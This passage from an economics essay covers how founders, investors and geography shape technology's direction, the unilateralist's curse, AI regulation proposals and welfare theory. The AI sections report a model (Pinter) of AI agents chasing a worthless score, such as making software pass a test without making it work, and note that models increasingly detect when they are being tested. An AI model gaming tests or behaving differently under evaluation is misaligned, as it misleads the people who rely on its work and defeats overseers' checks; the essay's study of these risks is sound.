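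This method works only if the laws affected start-ups in no other way. That is doubtful, because weaker non-compete agreements also make it easier for a start-up to hire engineers and for its rivals to hire them away.

These three results can all be right. A death comes at a random time and leaves nobody prepared, whereas investors usually replace a founder when they think they can find someone better. Ewens and Marx's result is about founders whom investors chose to replace, who were probably less suited to the job than the average founder. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found both effects in 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced their founders failed much more often, but the survivors grew considerably faster.

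The studies also measure different kinds of success. A new chief executive might cancel the founder's odd research projects, lose a few inventors and sell the company for a high price. Lee and colleagues would count that as a loss, while Ewens and Marx would count it as a gain. Shareholders sometimes seem to prefer that the founder be replaced. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of 53 public companies in which share prices fell on average when a senior manager died, but rose when that manager was the company's founder and chief executive.

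Kim and Kim (2026), in *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, found that a founder's departure affects employee retention more in older and larger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. By contrast, Becker and Hvide found weaker effects on performance in firms more than seven years old. An older company may therefore lose more employees than a younger one when its founder leaves, but its performance may suffer less.

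This evidence doesn't show whether the founder changed the direction of technology. Suppose a start-up makes heat pumps, and its sales fall by 60% after its founder dies. The country ends up with as many heat pumps as before if rivals take over the lost customers, but 60% fewer if nobody else makes them. The company's accounts look the same in both cases. Lee and colleagues come closest to measuring direction. They found that companies run by founders explored more unfamiliar technologies, but a technology that is new to one company may be familiar to its competitors.

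To measure the effect on direction, we would have to follow a whole field after an important person left it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) does this for science, using the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Their former collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' new papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some stars had apparently discouraged newcomers just by being there. Nobody has run an equally good test on technology founders, but a founder who dominates an industry could have the same effect. Removing her might then harm her company while helping the field.

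### Founders notice problems they have had

Josephine Cochrane patented a dishwasher in 1886 because she wanted to protect her fine china and was tired of washing it by hand. Many other people washed dishes, but most of them had little chance of becoming inventors. If inventors mostly work on problems they know about, who gets to invent affects what gets invented.

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between rich and poor families. Where children grew up also affected what they invented. Those from Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent computer technology,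 and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device companies, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women near them already did, but having more male inventors nearby made no difference.

The clearest evidence that what gets invented depends on who is inventing comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. They estimate that thousands of inventions for women are missing because so few inventors are women. In 2020, women were still only 12.8% of Americans who received patents, according to The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*.

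The makeup of the profession has an important but limited effect on the mix of inventions. Suppose men's teams produce 900 patents and women's teams 100, and that 10% of the men's patents and 13.5% of the women's concern women's health. That makes about 104 such patents, most of them by men. If each sex produced 500 patents instead, at the same rates, there would be about 118, or 14% more.

*Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) found something similar among founders. Women accounted for about 54% of the time spent on phone apps from venture-backed start-ups. Their share was 9.2 percentage points higher for apps from all-female founding teams than for apps from all-male ones. Most of the difference came from apps whose users were nearly all of one sex. Older founders of companies that made groceries and household goods also sold to somewhat older customers.

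In groceries and household goods, they found that the customers' sex was more strongly linked to the founder's sex than to a patent inventor's, which fits the idea that founders choose the goal and employees work out how to reach it. But with apps, the sex of the venture capitalists seemed to matter even more than that of the founders. The difference between apps backed only by women and apps backed only by men was 16 percentage points. This estimate is rough because few start-ups had a female investor, but it suggests that the people who choose which founders to fund also help set the direction of technology.

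Women may also find it easier to raise money for products aimed at women, in which case the pattern would partly reflect investors' expectations about female founders rather than what the founders wanted to build. To separate background from money, Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality*, used differences in the mix of students that Finns happened to study with. Those who had studied with more students from poorer families were more likely, if they became entrepreneurs, to start firms that made necessities. They earned no more by doing so, which makes it unlikely that they had just found a better market. The effects were largest among men and among people from rich families, so founders may not need to share their customers' background if they have spent time with people who do.

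The findings on family income are weaker. Finnish entrepreneurs with richer parents tended to work in industries that sell to richer customers, but when Einiö and colleagues left out farming, the link shrank by more than 90%. They also calculate that removing the barriers that keep women out of innovation would raise long-run economic growth from 2% a year to 3.4%, which would make the economy nearly twice as large after 50 years as it would be otherwise. The 3.4% figure comes from a model in which more inventors make growth permanently faster. The economist Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of American researchers had risen enormously since the Second World War without growth speeding up, so the figure is probably much too high.

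### Seeds for other people's pests

Geography can matter more than founders' personal backgrounds. American seed companies have worked hard on maize that resists the corn rootworm, a beetle that does great damage in the United States. The stalk borer that attacks maize in much of Africa has received far less attention, so seeds developed for American farmers may do little for farmers in Kenya.

In *Inappropriate Technology*, Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry measured how much farm productivity suffers when research focuses on other countries' pests and diseases. For each crop, they worked out how many pests and diseases a country shares with the countries that do most of the research. A country may share most of its wheat pests with the United States but few of its maize pests, so they could compare crops within the same country instead of comparing poor countries with rich ones, which differ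 in many other ways that affect farming. They found that countries used fewer new seed varieties, and produced less, for crops whose pests differed more from those in the leading research countries. They estimate that this mismatch accounts for 15–20% of the differences in farm productivity between countries.

Having more diverse founders would not by itself solve this problem. A Kenyan founder would know about the stalk borer, but her customers would still have little money, and investors would still see a larger market in Iowa. A different source of funding did help. From the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation, and later the Ford Foundation, paid scientists to breed wheat in Mexico and rice in the Philippines, and governments spread the new varieties across much of Asia and Latin America. Like founders, the foundations' trustees were unelected, but they didn't need to make a profit.

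### Has AI research narrowed?

If a few similar companies dominate a field, its researchers may all end up working on the same things. Acemoglu's theory of too little diversity predicts this even when everyone is able and well informed. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos looked for this pattern in AI by using the text of research papers to measure how varied their topics were. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) found that variety had stopped growing in the 2010s, and that companies' research was less varied than universities' but more influential. Companies concentrated on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, which needs a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, uses in health and effects on society.

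Companies have since become much more dominant. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025), compared papers on making AI safe and reliable from five leading companies and six American universities, published between 2020 and early 2025. The companies focused increasingly on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using the models, such as bias, and there was little research on risks in areas like health care and finance.

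This evidence shows that companies work on a narrower range of subjects, but not that they caused the whole field to narrow. Deep learning began to beat other methods around 2012, and university researchers would have had good reason to switch to it even without companies. Specialising in the method that works best also helps a field progress quickly, and progress since 2020 has been very fast.

The history of deep learning is a reason to worry, though. In the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers thought neural networks, the basis of the method, were a dead end. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others kept working on them, supported by university jobs and some Canadian public funding. They could do so partly because their experiments were cheap. Someone who now believes in an unpopular alternative to today's models may need tens of millions of dollars in computing power to show that it can compete,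 and the companies that own the computers have already invested in today's models.

AI also fits Clancy's distinction between trunk and branches. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they disagreed with how it was run, and then built a chatbot that works much like OpenAI's. In the summer of 2022, Google and Anthropic both had unreleased chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its rivals followed within months. If Altman had waited, the public would probably have got a similar product a little later. Founders seem to have more influence over the terms on which people can use a model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, and another founder with the same technology might have agreed.

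### The readers of the Encyclopédie

A country can benefit from a knowledgeable elite whether or not its members start companies. In the second half of the eighteenth century, thousands of French people paid a high price for Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that described the crafts and machines of the time in detail. Many of the buyers were nobles, officials, lawyers and priests.

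Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, used lists of subscribers to measure how many people in each French town followed science and technology. Towns with more subscribers per head grew faster after industry began to develop, around 1750, but not before. Towns with higher ordinary literacy were richer but did not grow faster. In the 1840s, firms in modern industries such as textiles were also more productive in places that had once had many subscribers. They conclude that people who followed science and technology helped their towns adopt the new machines, many of which came from Britain.

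The study can't completely rule out that towns differed in some other way that attracted both readers and industry. It also concerns the adoption of technology more than its direction. If Squicciarini and Voigtländer are right, a town gained from having many people who could recognise a good machine. The subscribers had no joint plan for French industry and no power to impose one, so their success doesn't support putting a few well-informed people in charge.

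## When one founder's mistake falls on everyone

When a founder makes a mistake, investors usually lose their money and everyone else carries on as before. A French town that bought a bad machine, for example, could go back to the old one. But some technologies could do irreversible harm to people who had nothing to do with them. Having many independent founders usually protects society against any one founder's poor judgement, but it adds to the risk when a technology is dangerous, because only one of them has to go ahead.

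### One approval or six

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, any one person can approve a project. In a hierarchy, several people must agree. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy. The market for start-ups is mostly a polyarchy, because a founder turned down by one investor can ask another.

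Suppose ten founders can each build the same new technology. Each judges it independently and would approve it 60% of the time if it is good for society and 10% of the time if it is bad. The chance that it goes ahead depends on how many of them must agree.

| Founders who must agree | Chance a good project goes ahead | Chance a bad project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 65% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 26% |
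| 3 | 98.8% | 7% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| 6 | 63% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 0.6% | almost zero |

Each of these founders turns down nine bad projects in ten, so none of them is reckless. But most bad projects still go ahead if any one founder can act alone.

Compared with a six-vote rule, free action lets through about 37 percentage points more of the good projects and 65 points more of the bad ones. It is therefore better only if

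0.37 × gain × odds that the project is good > 0.65 × harm

If a project is as likely to be good as bad, the harm from a bad one has to be less than about 0.56 times the gain from a good one. If the odds are nine to one that it is good, the harm can be up to about 5 times the gain. Electric scooters pass this test easily. A technology that could do 100 times as much harm as good would pass only if the odds that it was good were at least about 180 to one.

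Requiring six votes is strict, and the threshold could be set lower. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows how to find the best number of votes for a committee to require. In the example, if a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and a bad one does as much harm as a good one does good, the best rule is four votes. A fifth vote is worth requiring only if the harm is at least 10 times the gain, and a sixth only if it is at least 135 times. Requiring three founders to agree instead of one stops nearly nine-tenths of the bad projects that would have gone ahead, and loses about 1% of the good ones.

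These figures assume that the founders err independently. Real AI founders read the same research, have often worked at the same companies, and stand to profit from going ahead. Suppose one bad project in ten is so tempting that each founder approves it 55% of the time, while each approves the other bad projects only 5% of the time. Each founder still approves 10% of bad projects overall. If anyone can act alone, 46% of bad projects now go ahead instead of 65%, because the founders tend to err on the same projects. But under the six-vote rule, 5% go ahead instead of 0.015%, which is more than 300 times as many. A second opinion is therefore worth much more if it comes from someone with different information and nothing to gain.

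### Why investors let one partner decide

Some of the people most experienced at choosing risky projects deliberately let one person decide. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest venture capital firms investing in American start-ups, and 35 replied. For the very earliest investments, 60% of the firms let a single enthusiastic partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed it. For the next stage, only 20% relied on a single enthusiastic partner. For mature start-ups, the firms mostly wanted a majority or a consensus before investing.

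The firms said they did this to "catch outliers", according to the paper's later version, *Catching outliers*. A few early investments earn most of the money, and Malenko and colleagues show that one of these companies is more likely to have one extraordinary strength and several weaknesses than to be very good at everything. Each partner sees only some of these strengths and weaknesses, so most judge the company mediocre and vote against it. In a numerical example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance that at least one investment returns ten times its cost is 55.7% if a single champion is enough, 20.2% with majority voting and 15% if everyone has to agree.

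This works only if the partners want roughly the same thing. If each has a pet project, the fund ends up with too many bad ones. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, studied the records of an American start-up accelerator that received more than 7,000 applications. Choosing by consensus led to better companies on average. Relying on a single champion gave much more variable results, though it may have been better at finding the outliers. At the first stage, judges also scored founders who shared their sex, ethnicity or schooling 8–11% higher, mainly when they judged alone. So a champion's conviction may come partly from liking people similar to herself.

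A venture fund can use this rule because it can lose only the money it put into a bad investment. With a dangerous technology, the extreme outcome may be a loss instead of a gain, and the same reasoning then favours the opposite rule. One fatal flaw may matter more than several strengths, and only one person may be able to see it. If a biologist on a panel of ten thinks a new AI model could help someone start an epidemic, the other nine members' good impressions of it shouldn't count for much.

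### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England so he could hunt them. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. When many people can each do something that affects everyone, the person who does it is likely to have overestimated its value.

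In their model, an action has a true value of, say, −1, and each person's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action would do good. The chance that at least one person thinks so rises to about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though everyone in the model wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so replacing greedy founders with public-spirited ones would not solve the problem.

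Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. They can also ask themselves why nobody else has gone ahead. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if her own estimate is above 1, not just above zero. People can also accept a group decision even if they disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop some genetic engineering research until they had discussed its safety. They resumed it under shared guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the next year.

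A majority vote can also work if enough of the voters judge well. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among the people able to act leaves out anyone who thought the idea was bad and so never acquired the means. This is a serious problem with leaving AI safety to an agreement among founders, because most people who thought advanced AI was too dangerous to build didn't start companies to build it, and so would have no vote.

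The curse also works in reverse, when one person can block something good. Suppose each of ten officials would approve a good project 95% of the time. If each has a veto and they judge independently, they will block about 40% of good projects. Similarly, Fitzgerald and Ray found that if the accelerator's managers had screened applicants by the lowest score any judge gave, almost half of the companies they eventually chose might not have reached the first interview. In Landemore and Tang's stag hunt among AI companies, one refusal can also spoil a slowdown.

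Bostrom and colleagues also admit that much historical progress seems to have come from people who ignored everyone else's objections. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so a little extra recklessness helped. History is also an unreliable guide to the worst risks, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone.

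### How fast should a risky technology spread?

A society can adopt a technology slowly, rather than simply allowing or banning it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that makes the whole economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If one does come, some industries using the technology will be unable to give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that industries where the technology could do the least harm should adopt it first, and the rest should follow as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

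In their main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The disaster would cost each industry using the technology between one and five times its output, and half of those industries would be unable to switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

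Paradoxically, a better technology should spread more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because they assume that a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. For an industry at the top of the damage range that gets stuck with the technology at the start, we calculate from their equations that the loss, in today's terms, would be about 336 times a year's output with the slower-growing technology and 2,050 times with the faster one. The second figure is so large because the damage grows by 3.8% a year while they discount the future at 4%, so damage centuries from now counts almost as much as damage today. With a discount rate of 6%, the two figures would be about 143 and 207. The small gap between the growth and discount rates therefore makes the paradox stronger, but the case for gradual adoption doesn't depend on it.

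In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it could correct this if officials knew enough to set a different rate for each industry. Otherwise, they could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting. They may learn only by using the technology. Suppose the technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does harm of 3 in both. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then stop, they have a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second period, so the trial is worth 0.4 overall. If they can't,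 they also face a 40% chance of losing 2 in the second period, and the trial is worth −0.4.

So it matters how people would discover each kind of harm and whether they could reverse it. We probably can't find out how chatbots affect children's schoolwork without letting some schools use them, and a school can usually change its policy. Researchers should test in a laboratory whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies.

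### How much risk is growth worth?

Acemoglu and Lensman treat a disaster as a loss of output, however large. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers the possibility that AI kills everyone and asks when we should stop developing it.

We can see how his reasoning works with some simple numbers. Suppose AI makes people 10% richer each year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained. Another year is worth the risk as long as

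value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Suppose this ratio is 6 today. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

How long people should use AI depends on how much they value extra money once they are rich. If each doubling of income makes them equally better off, they should use it for 40 years, become about 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and the facts about AI stay the same, they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having accepted a risk of about 4%. The chance of extinction is much harder to estimate than this example suggests.

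Founders may not represent the public in this choice, since starting a company tends to attract people who mind risk less, as Hall and Woodward argued. If founders treat risks to everyone the way they treat risks to their own careers, a founder and an ordinary voter who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree by decades about when to stop.

This calculation also assumes that everyone shares equally in the growth. People who expect to gain little from AI have a reason to stop sooner. Someone with a disease that AI might cure has a reason to continue longer, because stopping also puts her life at risk.

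### Can prices keep AI in check?

Markets might also restrain the AI itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose AI agents pursue both profit and a score that is worthless to the owner. For example, an agent might make software pass a test without making it work.

When agents neglect useful work, companies have less for their employees to do, and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agents care about profit, they have less reason to neglect useful work further.

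But Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, also assumes that such neglect raises the risk of a loss that hits every company. If an hour of useful work adds $100 to profit, and an agent values an hour spent on its score the same as $97 of profit, the agent does the useful work. With a 10% chance of a disaster that wipes out half of all income, the useful hour is worth only $95 on average, while the score is worth as much as before. The agent then switches to the score, which raises the risk further. The same economy can therefore settle into a good state or a bad one.

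Each company that invests in AI treats this shared risk as something it can't affect, so companies together may invest too much. In the simplest version of the model, people would be better off if all companies cut their investment slightly. Pinter also gives a two-industry example where companies invest too little in one industry, so the result isn't a general argument for limiting AI.

Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied that agents would neglect little of their work for now. Pinter presents this as exploratory, and it is a weak basis for reassurance. Prices also restrain agents only if the agents care about profit, and an agent that cared only about its score wouldn't respond to wages.

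### Competition and spending on safety

A company that spends money on safety pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose it could spend $1 billion to make an accident one percentage point less likely, and the accident would cost the company $20 billion and other people $980 billion. The spending is worth $10 billion to society but only $200 million to the company. Competition can widen this gap, because a company that spends the money may fall behind its rivals. Pinter finds that if companies together move a little money from AI capacity to checking what AI agents do, everyone can benefit.

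There is little direct evidence about AI companies, because they don't publish comparable figures for safety spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing serious risks in 2025, though most such efforts remain voluntary. Several companies also added safeguards to new models after they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. So competition hasn't stopped companies from spending on safety, but they still released those models.

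Older industries provide better evidence. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among the smaller ones. Yet flying continued to get safer after 1978, when Congress opened the industry to much more competition. The Federal Aviation Administration kept enforcing safety rules, so airlines were free to compete on fares but not to skip maintenance.

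Competition can also make inspectors less strict. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more local competitors were more lenient when testing cars' exhaust emissions. Drivers could take their cars elsewhere if they expected to fail. AI companies that choose their own outside evaluators can put similar pressure on them, although a well-known evaluator also has a reputation to protect.

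### Should a company need approval to release a model?

In December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways the developers didn't intend.

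Requiring approval before release would turn a polyarchy into a small hierarchy. Founders would still choose what to build, but someone else would also have to agree before they could release it. In the earlier example, any of the ten founders could act alone. Adding a regulator who independently approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones would reduce the share of bad projects that go ahead from 65% to 6.5%, and the share of good ones from almost 100% to 90%. That trade-off is worthwhile if a bad project could do great harm, but not for an ordinary chatbot, so the rule should cover only the most powerful models.

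But the regulator would have to be this accurate, and its mistakes would have to differ from the companies'. If it relied on the companies' own tests, it would often be wrong about the same models. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often detect when they are being tested.

A power to block a model differs from a duty to approve it before release mainly when the regulator is slow or unsure. If the regulator can only block a model, the company can release it while officials are still deciding. If the regulator must approve it first, the public waits, and a cautious official may delay a useful model because people would blame her for a disaster but not for a late cure. Waiting is the better default for harm that nobody can reverse, such as that from publishing a dangerous model's weights. For most other harms, people can learn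 more from use, as Gans argues, and officials can step in later.

Approval at release would also miss harm a model does while only its developer is using it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could help with that. The draft's liability rule would make companies pay for more of the damage they cause, which, going by Acemoglu and Lensman's model, would slow them down. But a company worth $500 billion that did $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If a leading model loses half its value every six months, as Cochrane suggested, today's best model will have lost seven-eighths of its value by then, and the companies will be selling much more powerful ones.

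An American law would also leave other countries free to decide for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when people defer only to national laws, the unilateralist's curse applies to governments instead, and the government most optimistic about a technology is likely to be the one that allows it.

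## What economic theory can and cannot establish

Economic theory can show which conditions would make a disputed general claim true. For example, whether a company should need approval to release an AI model depends on a few quantities, such as how much harm a bad model could do and how often a regulator would be wrong. Theory alone cannot establish whether those conditions hold, and some of the dispute about founders is outside its scope.

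### The welfare theorem and how invention breaks it

The first welfare theorem, the most famous result of this kind, shows that competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. It holds if buyers and sellers all take prices as given and there is a market for everything anyone cares about.

The proof starts by supposing that another arrangement would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's share of it must cost more than she can afford at today's prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now. So the new arrangement is worth more at today's prices than everything the economy produces. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the new arrangement is impossible.

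An efficient outcome may still be terrible, since an economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient. The first welfare theorem also doesn't cover new technology, for reasons Arrow (1962) gives in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

Once somebody has discovered that a metal resists heat, letting another factory use that fact costs almost nothing, so the efficient price of the knowledge is about zero. At that price, nobody would fund the research. The discoverer also can't collect from everyone who benefits, such as a researcher who gets the idea of testing similar metals. Selling the information is hard too, because a buyer can't judge its worth until she has it, and then she has no need to pay. Research is also risky, and nobody will fully insure an inventor against failure because she would then have little reason to succeed. Arrow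 therefore expected free markets to invest too little in invention, especially in basic research.

His paper also bears on Thiel's argument for monopoly. Suppose customers would take 100 units of a product if it were free and one fewer for each dollar of its price, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $40. A competitive industry sells 40 units at $60, so an outside inventor can charge it a royalty of $20 a unit and earn $800. A monopolist earns $400 before the invention and $900 after, so the invention is worth only $500 to it. The invention would be worth $1,000 to society if the price fell to $40.

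An invention that cut the cost to $10 would be worth up to $3,250 to society, but the inventor could earn only $2,025 from it, or 62% of its potential value, compared with 80% for the smaller invention. Arrow tentatively suggested that markets are biased against major inventions for this sort of reason. Thiel could reply that the comparison concerns monopolists whom nobody can challenge. Arrow's paper treats a temporary lead won by inventing something as closer to competition, and a monopolist may also find it easier to keep the benefits of a discovery.

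Later economists found reasons to expect too much research instead. A company that joins a race to develop a drug lowers its rivals' chances of winning, but has no reason to take their loss into account. A slightly better heart drug may take most of the market from the existing one while adding little for patients. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, conclude that theory alone can't establish whether free markets reward innovation too much or too little.

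### Compared with what?

Arrow concluded that society would get the best amount of research only if the government, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, paid for it. Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that Arrow was comparing a real market with an ideal government, which he called the "nirvana approach". The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches only the first of two skaters and then gives the prize to the second.

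Suppose a market delivers 70 out of a possible 100. The missing 30 is a reason to hand the job to a public agency that would deliver 80, but not to one that would deliver 60.

Demsetz also thought economists were too quick to call a market inefficient because something was missing from it. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and nobody calls that inefficient. Similarly, if insurance against failed inventions would make inventors lazy, that is a drawback of the insurance, and it may be sensible not to offer it. He added that officials dislike risk too. For example, they could improve the postal service, but they fear losing votes if postal workers lose their jobs.

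Haapanen, Lenihan and Mariani argue in *Government Policy Failure in Public Support for Research and Development* that even benevolent officials can fund the wrong projects because companies know more about those projects than the officials do. None of the methods they compared, including grants and tax credits, was always the most efficient.

Demsetz's objection is right, but it also applies to his own side, because listing the failures of public agencies does not show that founders would do better. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of taking the nirvana approach himself in his earlier paper on private property. The Fraser Institute chapter is also inconsistent. It treats the absence of some insurance markets as a sign that markets work, because the insurance presumably wasn't worth its cost, but it treats the existence of rice subsidies as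 evidence that government doesn't work. A fair comparison would allow for hidden reasons behind both the missing markets and the subsidies, or behind neither.

### Fixing one problem at a time

Even a well-run government can do harm by correcting a real market failure. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a market has several failures, removing one of them may make the result worse, which economists call the theory of the second best.

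Suppose a single company makes a weedkiller for $20 a unit, and each unit does $40 of damage to rivers, which the company doesn't pay for. Customers again buy 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. The monopolist charges $60 and sells 40 units. This happens to be the ideal price, because it equals the production cost plus the damage, and society gains $800. If the government breaks up the monopoly and the price falls to $20, customers buy 80 units. The extra 40 units cost society $800 more than they are worth to customers, which cancels the entire gain.

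Someone who wants to open up AI to more competitors also has to consider that competition could increase risk if companies don't pay for the risks they create, even though cheaper AI would benefit customers.

The *Cato Journal* article *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* objects that second-best theory suits blackboard demonstrations and can't help with public issues. It's true that a theory in which almost any reform might backfire doesn't tell anyone which reform to choose. Lipsey himself went further in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, arguing that some of the "distortions" in welfare economics drive growth. For instance, a high markup may attract the people who will invent a better product.

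### Models that disagree about direction

Economic theory is even less settled on the direction of technology than on its rate. One reason markets may favour the wrong projects is that innovators capture a larger share of the value of some projects than of others. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that this can happen even when the shares are equal, because too many people pursue the same popular projects.

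Suppose there are two researchers and two problems, and solving them is worth $300 million and $100 million, both to whoever solves them and to society. One researcher working on a problem has a 40% chance of solving it, and two have a 50% chance between them. If both work on the bigger problem, the expected value is $150 million. If they split up, it is $160 million. But each expects $75 million from sharing the bigger problem and only $40 million from moving to the smaller one, so both stay. Patents don't help, because they give people rights over solutions and the inefficiency arises because nobody owns the problem. In one simple version of the model with many problems, the best allocation of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the market's.

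Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that companies race for projects that are easy but less valuable. Suppose a treatment for an epidemic would be worth $100 million if found this year and nothing later, while an allergy pill would be worth $60 million in either year. Each of two companies can add 25 percentage points to the chance of finding the treatment, and either can certainly make the pill. They should both work on the treatment this year and make the pill next year, for an expected total of $110 million. But each company would then expect only $55 million, with $25 million from the treatment and $30 million from an even chance of being first with the pill. It could earn $60 million by making the pill now while its rival works on the treatment. Its rival has the same incentive, so both race for the pill and neither looks for the treatment.

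An official looking at the results would see a useful allergy pill and no sign of a problem. Bryan and Lemus conclude that correcting the direction of research requires information about inventions that companies could have made but didn't. Patents and prizes reward only what somebody has invented. In an earlier abstract of their paper, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus warned that such policies might do worse than leaving the market alone.

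The researchers in the first example should spread out, but the companies in the second should work together on the harder project. The remedies differ mostly because a second team adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of success in the first example, whereas in the second example it adds as much as the first team did. If battery researchers needed to learn from one another, as Kortum suspects, crowding would be better still. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that the bias they describe may not arise under Bryan and Lemus's assumptions.

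Models of path dependence lead to a similar disagreement about how much governments should do. If each technology builds only on its own past, as in Acemoglu's simplest models, clean energy may never catch up with fossil fuels without a very large government push. Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, points out that new technologies often borrow from old ones. For example, Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries.

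Donald used American patent citations to estimate how much technologies borrow from one another, then calculated the best subsidies with and without borrowing. He expressed them as a percentage of the usual gap between what innovation is worth to society and what it yields to innovators. Without borrowing, subsidies for clean transport should start at about 350% of this gap and fall over a century. With borrowing, and with a proper price on carbon, they should average only 38% over that century. A carbon price of $51 a ton plus a 30% research credit would still take 83 years to achieve half of its eventual effect on transport technology.

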